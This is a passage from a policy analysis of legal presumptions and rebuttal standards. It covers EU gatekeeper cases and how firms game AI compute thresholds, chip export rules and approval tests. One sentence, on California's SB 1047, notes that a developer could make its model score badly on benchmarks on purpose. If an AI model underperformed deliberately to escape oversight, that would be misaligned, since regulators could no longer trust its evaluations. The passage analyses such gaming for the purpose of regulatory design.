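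| Presumed fact | Trigger |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| The service is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
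| The company's position is entrenched and durable | The service met both user limits in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the European Commission within two months and attach any rebuttal. The Commission then has 45 working days to accept the rebuttal outright, reject it, or open an investigation, which it tries to finish within five months.

The company has to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its service is an exception, and these arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued in court that raising doubts should be enough to get an investigation. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) instead requires arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, although the company does not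 have to disprove it conclusively. Any argument that relates directly to the presumption is allowed, with or without figures. The law excludes economic arguments about market definition or a company's efficiency, which would otherwise have turned every case into a long competition dispute.

### Rebuttals that succeeded

Companies filed ten rebuttals with their first notifications in July 2023. The European Commission accepted three outright, rejected three and investigated four.

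| Service | First decision | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted | None of them designated |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Investigated | All four cleared in February 2024 |
| TikTok | Rejected | Upheld by the General Court; appeal pending |
| Meta's Messenger | Rejected | Upheld by the General Court |
| Meta's Marketplace | Rejected | Removed from the list in 2025; original designation annulled in 2026 |

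Microsoft argued that businesses do not need it to reach Outlook.com users, because they can write to those users from any email service. It reported that on one day, 19 July 2023, Outlook.com users received between 5 and 10 billion messages, of which only 40 to 50 million, or at most about 1 per cent, came from other Outlook.com accounts. The European Commission accepted that a service with so little control over who reaches its users was not an important gateway, despite its size. It accepted a similar argument for Gmail.

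In the same decision, the Commission was not persuaded by Microsoft's other arguments. Microsoft said that its terms restricted Outlook.com to personal use, but the Commission looked at how people actually used it, and Microsoft's own data suggested that 2 to 4 per cent of users might be using it for work. The Commission also did not think it was enough that people could easily switch or use several email services.

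Samsung argued that few people used its browser compared with others. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100038 Samsung* (2023) reports that the browser had 3.67 per cent of European page views, and falling, against about 60 per cent for Google's Chrome and 20 per cent for Apple's Safari. The browser also ran on Google's software for displaying web pages, so Google controlled much of what a gatekeeper would control. Samsung's evidence distinguished between someone's main browser and one they open once a month, which the threshold of 45 million users does not do.

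Microsoft rebutted the presumption for its Edge browser on similar grounds, but only after an investigation, perhaps because it installs Edge on every Windows computer. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the Commission's decision. In September 2026 the General Court ruled that Opera was entitled to sue but dismissed its case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a summary of the judgment, the Commission could rely on Edge's low usage and its dependence on Google's software. Opera's right to sue still matters because a rival has the knowledge and motive to find faults in a rebuttal that a regulator might miss.

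Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek* calls the Commission's approach "irregular" because it rejected most arguments that were not based on size but accepted such arguments for the two email services. The criticism has some merit, but in each successful rebuttal the company explained why having many users did not give its service the power it normally would.

### Why TikTok's arguments failed

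ByteDance did not dispute that TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold, or that its own global value was above €75 billion. It argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, that it lacked their web of connected services, and that most of its users also used other social networks (multi-homing).

ByteDance's argument that its users also used other networks, known as multi-homing, failed because the same was true across the industry. In ByteDance's own data, more than 65 per cent of the users of every network it mentioned also used two others. If that were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper, although the law explicitly covers social networks. Multi-homing does not distinguish gatekeepers from other services, just as a test that unsafe AI systems pass as often as safe ones does not show which systems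 are safe.

ByteDance's evidence did not cover how people divided their time between social networks, and figures on this might have helped its case. Someone who watches TikTok for two hours a day and opens Facebook once a week counts as a user of both, but a business that wants to reach that person needs TikTok. The Commission pointed out that TikTok users, especially young ones, spent more time on it than users of other networks spent on theirs. The court also found that ByteDance had merely asserted that it had no web of connected services, although it was in the best position to describe its own products. TikTok had in any case grown to half the size of Facebook without one.

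The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it no longer was, because it had since strengthened its position even after Meta and Google launched copies of its short-video format, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*.

The court agreed with ByteDance on one point. The Commission had called the company's low turnover in Europe irrelevant because its market value passed the alternative limit. The court held that this was a mistake, since a company can use low turnover as part of a rebuttal. But the rest of ByteDance's evidence was too weak for the mistake to change the result.

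ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing, its lawyer again stressed that 70 to 80 per cent of TikTok's users also used several other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the parts of the appeal he had been asked to consider. Under his version of the standard, arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses" (quoted in Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). He added that the Commission has to investigate once a company meets that standard. The court has not yet ruled.

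Schrepel objects that the DMA reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company may bring new evidence to court. Biondi reads the DMA as requiring a company to submit all its evidence with its notification. That rule stops companies from withholding their best evidence, but it is harsh on a company that discovers important evidence later.

### Marketplace and the limit of twenty listings

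Meta's Marketplace, where Facebook users sell things to each other, shows how a company can change the facts after a presumption is triggered. Meta did not record which sellers were businesses, so the Commission counted "power sellers", a category Meta had used internally for people who posted many listings, and found more than 100,000 a year.

On 31 July 2023, four weeks after notifying the Commission, Meta limited each Marketplace user to 20 listings a month per category, or five for cars and property. That was below the threshold for a power seller, so by the Commission's own measure Marketplace no longer had any business users. The Commission designated it anyway in September, describing the limits as a future change. In June 2026, the General Court of the European Union annulled that part of the decision (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). The court found that the Commission should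 have considered the service as it was on the day of the decision, and that it had not explained how Marketplace could still have business users.

The court did not decide whether Meta had removed the traders or only made them harder to count. The Commission argued that someone could still post 240 listings a year in one category, and that a single listing could offer many items, but it raised these reasonable points too late. Meta had dealt with the law's concern if the limits drove professional sellers away, but had only lowered the count if the same people kept trading with fewer listings. The DMA forbids companies to split up a service to stay under its thresholds, but it is not obvious that capping listings counts as splitting. By April 2025, after Meta had made further changes, the Commission accepted that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users.

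Messenger could not avoid the presumption in the same way. It had millions of business users, hundreds of times the threshold, and Meta's evidence was weak. Meta's multi-homing figure covered only Germany in a single year, and Meta produced one document for the first time in court, which was too late.

### What carries over to AI

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's compute threshold use the DMA's "manifestly" test, so if the Court of Justice confirms the General Court's standard, AI companies' arguments will probably need a high degree of plausibility too. A developer whose model lags far behind the leading ones could argue as Samsung did. Arguing that customers can choose among several equally capable models would probably fail, because that is true of every model at the frontier.

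The forced-labour and gatekeeper rules also suggest that companies will dispute the trigger for a presumption when that is easier than disputing the presumed fact. Importers prove where their silicon came from rather than how the workers were treated, and Meta changed who counted as a business user. This does little harm if the trigger is closely tied to the danger, as an origin in Xinjiang is. It would do more harm with training compute, which is less closely tied to danger.

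The main difference from AI oversight is that these two presumptions concern facts that exist before any dispute, such as which mine silicon came from or how many users a platform has. Even these facts were hard to establish. Meta estimated Messenger's business users over three years from data for September 2020, and Samsung could not count its browser's business users at all. An evaluator cannot count dangerous capabilities in this way and has to infer them from tests. A rebuttal that was sound when it was made may also be wrong three months later.

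Mistakes are also easier to correct in these two fields than they can be with AI models. CBP can hold a container at the port while the importer looks for documents, and the Commission took Marketplace off its list about 19 months after adding it. If a regulator wrongly clears a model that anyone can download, the regulator cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The forced-labour law also had an advantage that an AI rule may lack. An importer that cannot get evidence from Xinjiang can buy from another supplier and prove where those goods came from, so it can keep selling solar panels even if the rebuttal standard is nearly impossible to meet. A developer whose model cannot pass any accepted safety test may have no alternative, since every model of similar ability could have the same problem.

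## Which features of a presumption resist gaming

Gaming means escaping a rule's burden without reducing the risk the rule addresses. The table compares the main presumptions about AI, chips, imports and online platforms. In the last column, "experience" marks documented behaviour, and "argument" marks gaming that a rule's design seems to encourage.

| Presumption | Trigger | Presumed fact | Who must rebut | Accepted evidence | Who decides | Gaming |
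|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | A more capable model | It is dangerous | The company | Evaluations and safety cases | The company's leaders | Experience: Anthropic loosened a security standard days before it applied |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | A plan to release an advanced model | It is unsafe | The developer | Tests by outside bodies | A regulator | Argument: private rehearsals and repeated attempts |
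| EU AI Act, large models | Over 10²⁵ training operations | High-impact capabilities | The provider | Evidence of low capability, not safeguards | The Commission | Argument: methods that save training compute |
| EU AI Act, listed uses | A listed intended use | Significant risk | The provider | A written self-assessment | The provider, unless an authority objects | Argument: careful wording and early launches |
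| US foundry rule | An advanced manufacturing process | The chip is controlled | The foundry or packaging company | An attestation from a qualifying company | Nobody, since a valid attestation is enough | Experience: press reports of front companies ordering chips just under the transistor limit |
| US chip licences for China | An application to export an advanced chip | Officials should refuse | The exporter | Nine certifications for some chips, otherwise undefined | The Bureau of Industry and Security | Experience: smuggling. Argument: false statements by customers |
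| EU Product Liability Directive | Withheld evidence, a broken safety rule or another listed ground | A defect or its causal link to the harm | The manufacturer | Not specified | A court | Argument: keeping no logs, or flooding claimants with them |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Having developed the model | The developer is the manufacturer | The developer | Proof that someone else's alteration caused the harm | A court | Argument: blaming whoever fine-tuned the model |
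| Hiller and Sewell's proposal | An opaque system that makes decisions about people | It is flawed or biased | The developer or vendor | An explanation or other rebuttal | A court | Argument: plausible explanations written afterwards |
| Rhode Island bill | Conduct that would suggest intent in a person | The system had that intent | The developer | Anything that persuades the jury | A jury | Argument: selective logs |
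| Colorado (2024, repealed) and Texas | Compliance in Colorado, nothing in Texas | Reasonable care | The attorney general | Proof of carelessness | A court | Argument: paperwork without precautions in Colorado |
| EU harmonised standards | Meeting a listed standard | Conformity with the law | The authority | Proof that the system fails the standard or the law | The authority | Argument: weak standards written by industry |
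| US forced-labour law | A link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Forced labour | The importer | Clear and convincing evidence | The US border agency | Experience: hidden origins and separate supply chains |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Size and user numbers | The company is a gatekeeper | The company | Substantiated arguments | The Commission | Experience: Meta capped listings, though perhaps not as gaming |

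Most documented gaming involved avoiding a trigger or bypassing the whole procedure. Few firms are known to have rebutted a presumption with false evidence, but such cases would usually stay hidden.

### When a bluff pays

Suppose a developer knows that its AI system is unsafe but can apply for approval anyway, hoping that the test will miss the problem. Let *f* be the false-pass rate (the probability that an unsafe system passes), *G* the developer's gain from approval and *C* the cost of applying. A bluff pays on average when

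*f* × *G* > *C*.

If a bluff costs $5 million to attempt and gains $500 million when it succeeds, the regulator has to keep the false-pass rate below 1 per cent to make bluffing unprofitable. At 2 per cent, each bluff would earn an average of $5 million after costs.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, showed that a regulator who announces such a test in advance and sticks to it does not need to know how many potential applicants have bad products, because those who know their products are bad stay away. The regulator therefore does not need a prior probability of danger, which is the hardest number to find for the error-cost rule. Tetenov also found that a regulator who expects some good applications should be slightly more lenient, because the first bad products this attracts are barely harmful. That result assumes that harm increases gradually from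 zero, so it is a poor guide if even a slightly substandard AI system could cause a disaster.

The right false-pass rate depends on how much the applicant pays for the test and how much it gains by passing. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose an average of $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would make an average of $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would be ineffective.

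Bates and colleagues applied the same reasoning to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo has less than a one in a thousand chance of approval, and submitting one loses money on average even if approval is worth $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, submitting a placebo with the same potential payoff earns an average of $444 million. These figures show when submitting a placebo would be profitable, but they don't measure how often companies do it.

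In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) put the acceptable false-pass rate at around 15 per cent for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval. AI tests may have to be much stricter, because they can cost little compared with the gain from a release. A $1 million test before a launch worth $10 billion would need a false-pass rate below 0.01 per cent.

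Fines can also deter bluffing. Suppose the regulator later discovers half of all false passes and fines each developer $800 million. The expected fine is $400 million, which reduces the average gain from a false pass from $500 million to $100 million. A test with a false-pass rate of up to 5 per cent then deters bluffing as well as one with a 1 per cent rate did without fines. If the fine were $1 billion, a false pass would be worth nothing on average, so bluffing would not pay however weak the test.

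A bluffer will also choose the weakest test it can. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), applicants decide how much evidence to collect, and those with inferior products always choose the smallest sample allowed. A small sample costs less and leaves more to luck. The regulator should therefore set a minimum sample size and account for repeated attempts when it calculates the false-pass rate.

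### Where the calculation fails

Fines deter only firms that can pay them. The EU AI Act's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in turnover. If the regulator caught half of all false passes, a false pass would be worth $350 million on average, and the false-pass rate would have to be below about 1.4 per cent. For a start-up with $20 million to lose, the limit would be just above 1 per cent. A regulator could demand the money in advance as a bond, but few start-ups could afford one.

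The calculation also assumes that the developer knows its system is unsafe. Tetenov gives an example in which a company thinks its product is 90 per cent likely to be harmful and 10 per cent likely to be excellent. Approval is worth $10 million to the company if the product is excellent and nothing if it is harmful (the units are arbitrary), and applying costs $500,000. The test passes about 84 per cent of excellent products and 16 per cent of harmful ones. Applying earns the company an average of about $340,000, but the harmful products that pass do more damage than the excellent ones do good. The company applies without knowing whether its product is harmful, so the regulator has to fall back on weighing the error of approving a harmful product against the error of rejecting an excellent one.

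Making developers pay for harm may not solve this either. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes on expected harm fall short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs. An overconfident developer will ignore a penalty it doesn't expect to pay. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial. If there is a trial, the regulator would use its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

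Demanding more evidence can backfire when nobody knows whether a product is safe. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company and a regulator who start out equally uncertain. The company pays for the research, and both see the results. A regulator who has not committed to a standard keeps asking for more evidence because the company is paying for it. The company expects this and gives up early on doubtful products, including some good ones. Both do better if the regulator commits in advance to an easier standard.

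Tetenov's model supports strict rules because it assumes that companies know things the regulator does not, whereas Henry and Ottaviani assume that companies have no such private knowledge. The better advice for AI depends on how much developers know about their own systems. Developers probably know a lot about ordinary faults, but they may know much less about the most dangerous abilities, since OpenAI underestimated its model's abilities before the Hugging Face attack.

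Both models support announcing the rebuttal standard in advance. The EU has announced only a loose standard for rebutting its compute presumption, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel says the Commission has broad discretion over rebuttals. The US presumption of denial for chip exports has no defined standard.

### Firms that stay just below a threshold

A firm doesn't need to bluff if it can avoid the presumption altogether. Economists look for such avoidance by counting firms near a regulatory threshold. If many more firms are just below the threshold than the overall pattern would predict, some have probably adjusted their size to avoid the rule.

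Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found such clusters among US public companies below several thresholds for disclosure and governance duties. They used the clusters to estimate what firms would pay to avoid the rules, and put the total compliance cost at 4.1 per cent of market value for the median company. According to Columbia Business School, they compared company sizes with those before the rules existed, so the clusters are unlikely to be a coincidence.

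Public officials also game thresholds. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, studied government purchasing in Colombia, where contracts below a certain value can skip an open tender. The limit changes every January with the minimum wage. The estimated values of contracts clustered just below the current limit, not below the previous year's. Contracts held just under the limit attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it and brought smaller discounts. Officials could also enlarge a contract after awarding it, and 46.2 per cent of the contracts they had kept under the limit ended up above it.

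An AI developer could game a compute threshold by stopping a training run just below it, releasing the model and then training it further. The EU prevents this by counting later training by the same provider towards the total. There is no count of AI training runs that stop just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, partly because many developers keep their compute figures secret.

Firms do not always cluster just below a threshold. *Adults in the room?* (2023) found no sign of clustering below a revenue threshold that exempts small firms from audits. An audit may have cost these firms less than keeping their revenue below the threshold.

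The US export controls of October 2022 applied to powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met that threshold. Nvidia then sold China a version called the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*. This was legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The bureau dropped the speed criterion in October 2023.

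### Six features and their limits

Each of six features can make gaming less attractive by changing the firm's calculation, but each leaves the firm with something else to try.

| Feature | Effect on the firm's calculation | What the firm may try instead |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that is costly to falsify and visible to a third party | Makes lying about the trigger expensive | Changing the product just enough to avoid the trigger |
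| Evidence from someone the firm does not choose or pay | Lowers the false-pass rate | Limiting what the outsider can see |
| A power to act below the threshold | Reduces the gain from staying below it | Counting on the regulator not to notice |
| Missing records that count against their holder | Reduces the gain from silence | Never creating the records |
| Penalties for false rebuttal | Reduce the gain from a false pass | Applying through a company that cannot pay |
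| Thresholds that expire or change | Shorten the life of a workaround | Launching before the change |

### A trigger that is hard to fake

The foundry rule has the most reliable trigger of the AI-related cases, because a customer cannot disguise a foundry's own manufacturing process. The A800 shows that a trigger can be hard to fake but easy to avoid. Anyone with the right equipment could measure the chip's speed, but Nvidia avoided the controls without falsifying anything. It changed the one feature that triggered them and kept most of what made the chip useful for training AI. A good trigger must therefore also be a feature that a firm cannot change without making the product less dangerous.

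Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) explains that the bureau's 2023 revision limited performance per square millimetre of silicon, so that buyers could not get round the rule by combining many smaller chips. The revision set the limit at 5.92, just under the A100's 6.04.

Training compute is easier to game. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten, and that enlarging a smaller trained model can save 20 to 76 per cent. With the full tenfold saving, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations using 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU's threshold. These estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

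Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for the savings when they calculate a model's compute. That would cover more of the dangerous models but make the trigger less reliable, because the savings are an estimate that the developer can dispute. A cloud company's bills can confirm how much computing the developer used.

### Evidence from outsiders

The best evidence for any of the six features comes from the pollution audits that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, the 233 factories under the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and spot checks together, plus a bonus for accurate auditors in the second year. The trial therefore did not test whether random assignment would work on its own. A law that took the choice of auditor away from AI developers but left out the spot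 checks might achieve much less.

Auditor independence is also hard to arrange in a small industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that make it. The paper recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can move to companies they have audited, and restrictions on selling those companies other services. It also recommends limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. Because there are about five frontier developers, most auditors would need other business to meet that limit.

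Independent assessors can do little without access, as the narrow terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments suggest. But a firm's own evidence can be good enough if someone with opposing interests can challenge it. Microsoft and Samsung rebutted the gatekeeper presumption largely with their own figures, and a rival browser maker was able to go to court to contest one of Microsoft's successful rebuttals. The case for outside evidence is therefore strongest where nobody else can check the firm's claims, as with tests on an unreleased model.

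### Acting below a threshold and changing it

A regulator's power to act against firms below the threshold makes staying there less valuable only if firms expect the regulator to use it. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by staying below the threshold, with a 5 per cent chance of losing that saving because the regulator steps in. The power then reduces the expected saving by only $1 million. The European Commission can designate models below its compute threshold, but its small evaluation team and its narrow reading of the duty to notify probably keep the chance of intervention low.

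The 2023 chip controls were more predictable. They created a second category for chips just below the main limits, according to Rhodium Group. This works without officials having to notice each chip, but designers can aim below the second set of limits too. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, by contrast, was fast but unpredictable.

Thresholds for AI also need revising because they go out of date. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the threshold doesn't change, the Commission may have to consider rebuttals for dozens of models far from the frontier.

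Revising limits does less to prevent gaming. Colombia's limits change every year, and the clustering moves with them. Announcing a change in advance can also cause a rush to act before it takes effect. Colombia bans most contracts without competition in the four months before a presidential election, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that such contracts rose by 209 per cent in the two weeks before the ban. The EU's exemption for most high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 gives developers a similar reason to release systems before the deadline. Applying new rules to existing products after a short grace period would remove much of that incentive.

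Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically. An early draft of California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A developer could not have avoided coverage just by training more efficiently. But applying the rule would have required comparing models on benchmarks, and a developer could have made its model score badly on purpose. The final bill instead used a fixed amount of compute and a minimum training cost.

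### Missing records and false statements

The Product Liability Directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence can encourage them to keep no logs unless another law requires logging. A regulator can use a substitute measure when records are missing, but the firm may be able to change that measure easily, as Meta did when it capped Marketplace listings.

Firms may also lack records for innocent reasons. For example, importers abandon cheap shipments because proving where they came from costs more than the goods are worth. Holding missing records against a firm is fairest when the law specified in advance which records to keep and keeping them was cheap. Logs of an AI agent's actions are usually cheap to keep, but a complete history of its training data may not be.

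The effect of penalties for false statements depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If the regulator discovered only 10 per cent of false passes instead of half, the $800 million fine in the earlier example would reduce the value of a false pass from $500 million to $420 million. The false-pass rate would then have to be below about 1.2 per cent, which is only slightly higher than the limit with no fine. The threat of prosecution did not stop the Texas chip smugglers from using false shipping papers.

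Heavy penalties can also discourage useful work. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani conclude in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022) that liability should not apply to activities with large benefits for other people, because it would deter too many such activities. A regulator can limit this effect by punishing lies and concealed test results rather than every approval that turns out to be wrong. Developers who reported everything they knew would then have less reason to hide a fault they discovered later.

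### What strictness costs

Every test keeps some safe systems off the market. Suppose applying costs $5 million and 80 per cent of safe systems pass. A developer whose safe system would earn less than $6.25 million if approved will not apply, because its expected earnings would be less than the cost. Hossain and colleagues count these missing applications as errors, along with wrongful rejections, and point out that low-cost drugs and drugs for rare diseases are especially at risk. An AI tool for a rare disease or a little-used language could have the same problem. The regulator would never see an application, so it might not notice the loss.

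High application costs also favour established firms. If a regulator raised the cost of applying from $5 million to $25 million, a 5 per cent false-pass rate would be low enough to deter bluffing without fines. But the developer of a safe system would then apply only if the system were worth more than $31.25 million. A large company could easily afford the higher cost, but a start-up might not apply.

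Ewens and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in financial regulation. Regulatory costs influenced private firms' decisions to go public more than public firms' decisions to go private, so they mainly deterred newcomers. But rising costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of US public companies. The tightened foundry rule could have a stronger effect on small chip designers without individual approval.

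Strict rules can also move an activity instead of stopping it. Chinese companies rented controlled chips in other countries when they could not import them, and solar manufacturers sent their Xinjiang materials to customers outside the United States. The problem may be worse for AI models, because people can download a model developed abroad under weaker rules, and customs officers have no shipment to stop.

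If firms cannot realistically gather enough evidence to rebut a presumption, they stop trying and concentrate on avoiding its trigger, as importers seem to have done with goods from Xinjiang. A presumption that AI developers could rebut in theory but not in practice might amount to a ban, even if lawmakers had never decided that a ban was worth its drawbacks.

Regulators can soften this choice by granting more permission as the evidence gets stronger. Bates and colleagues propose capping an applicant's earnings according to the strength of its results, so that nobody can expect to profit from a product they know is bad. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to applicants who keep testing and stop whenever they like. They score evidence so that a bad product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and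 at most a 1 in 180 chance of ever reaching 180.

Suppose applying costs $5 million. The regulator lets a developer earn $50 million from a limited release once its evidence scores 20, and another $450 million from full release at 180. An unsafe system would earn at most 50/20 + 450/180 = $5 million on average, so its developer could not expect to profit from applying, however long it kept testing. The developer of a safe system could start earning much sooner than under a single strict test. But the scheme limits only the developer's gains and not the harm the system does. It would suit an agent that the developer can switch off, but not a model whose weights anyone could copy during the limited release.
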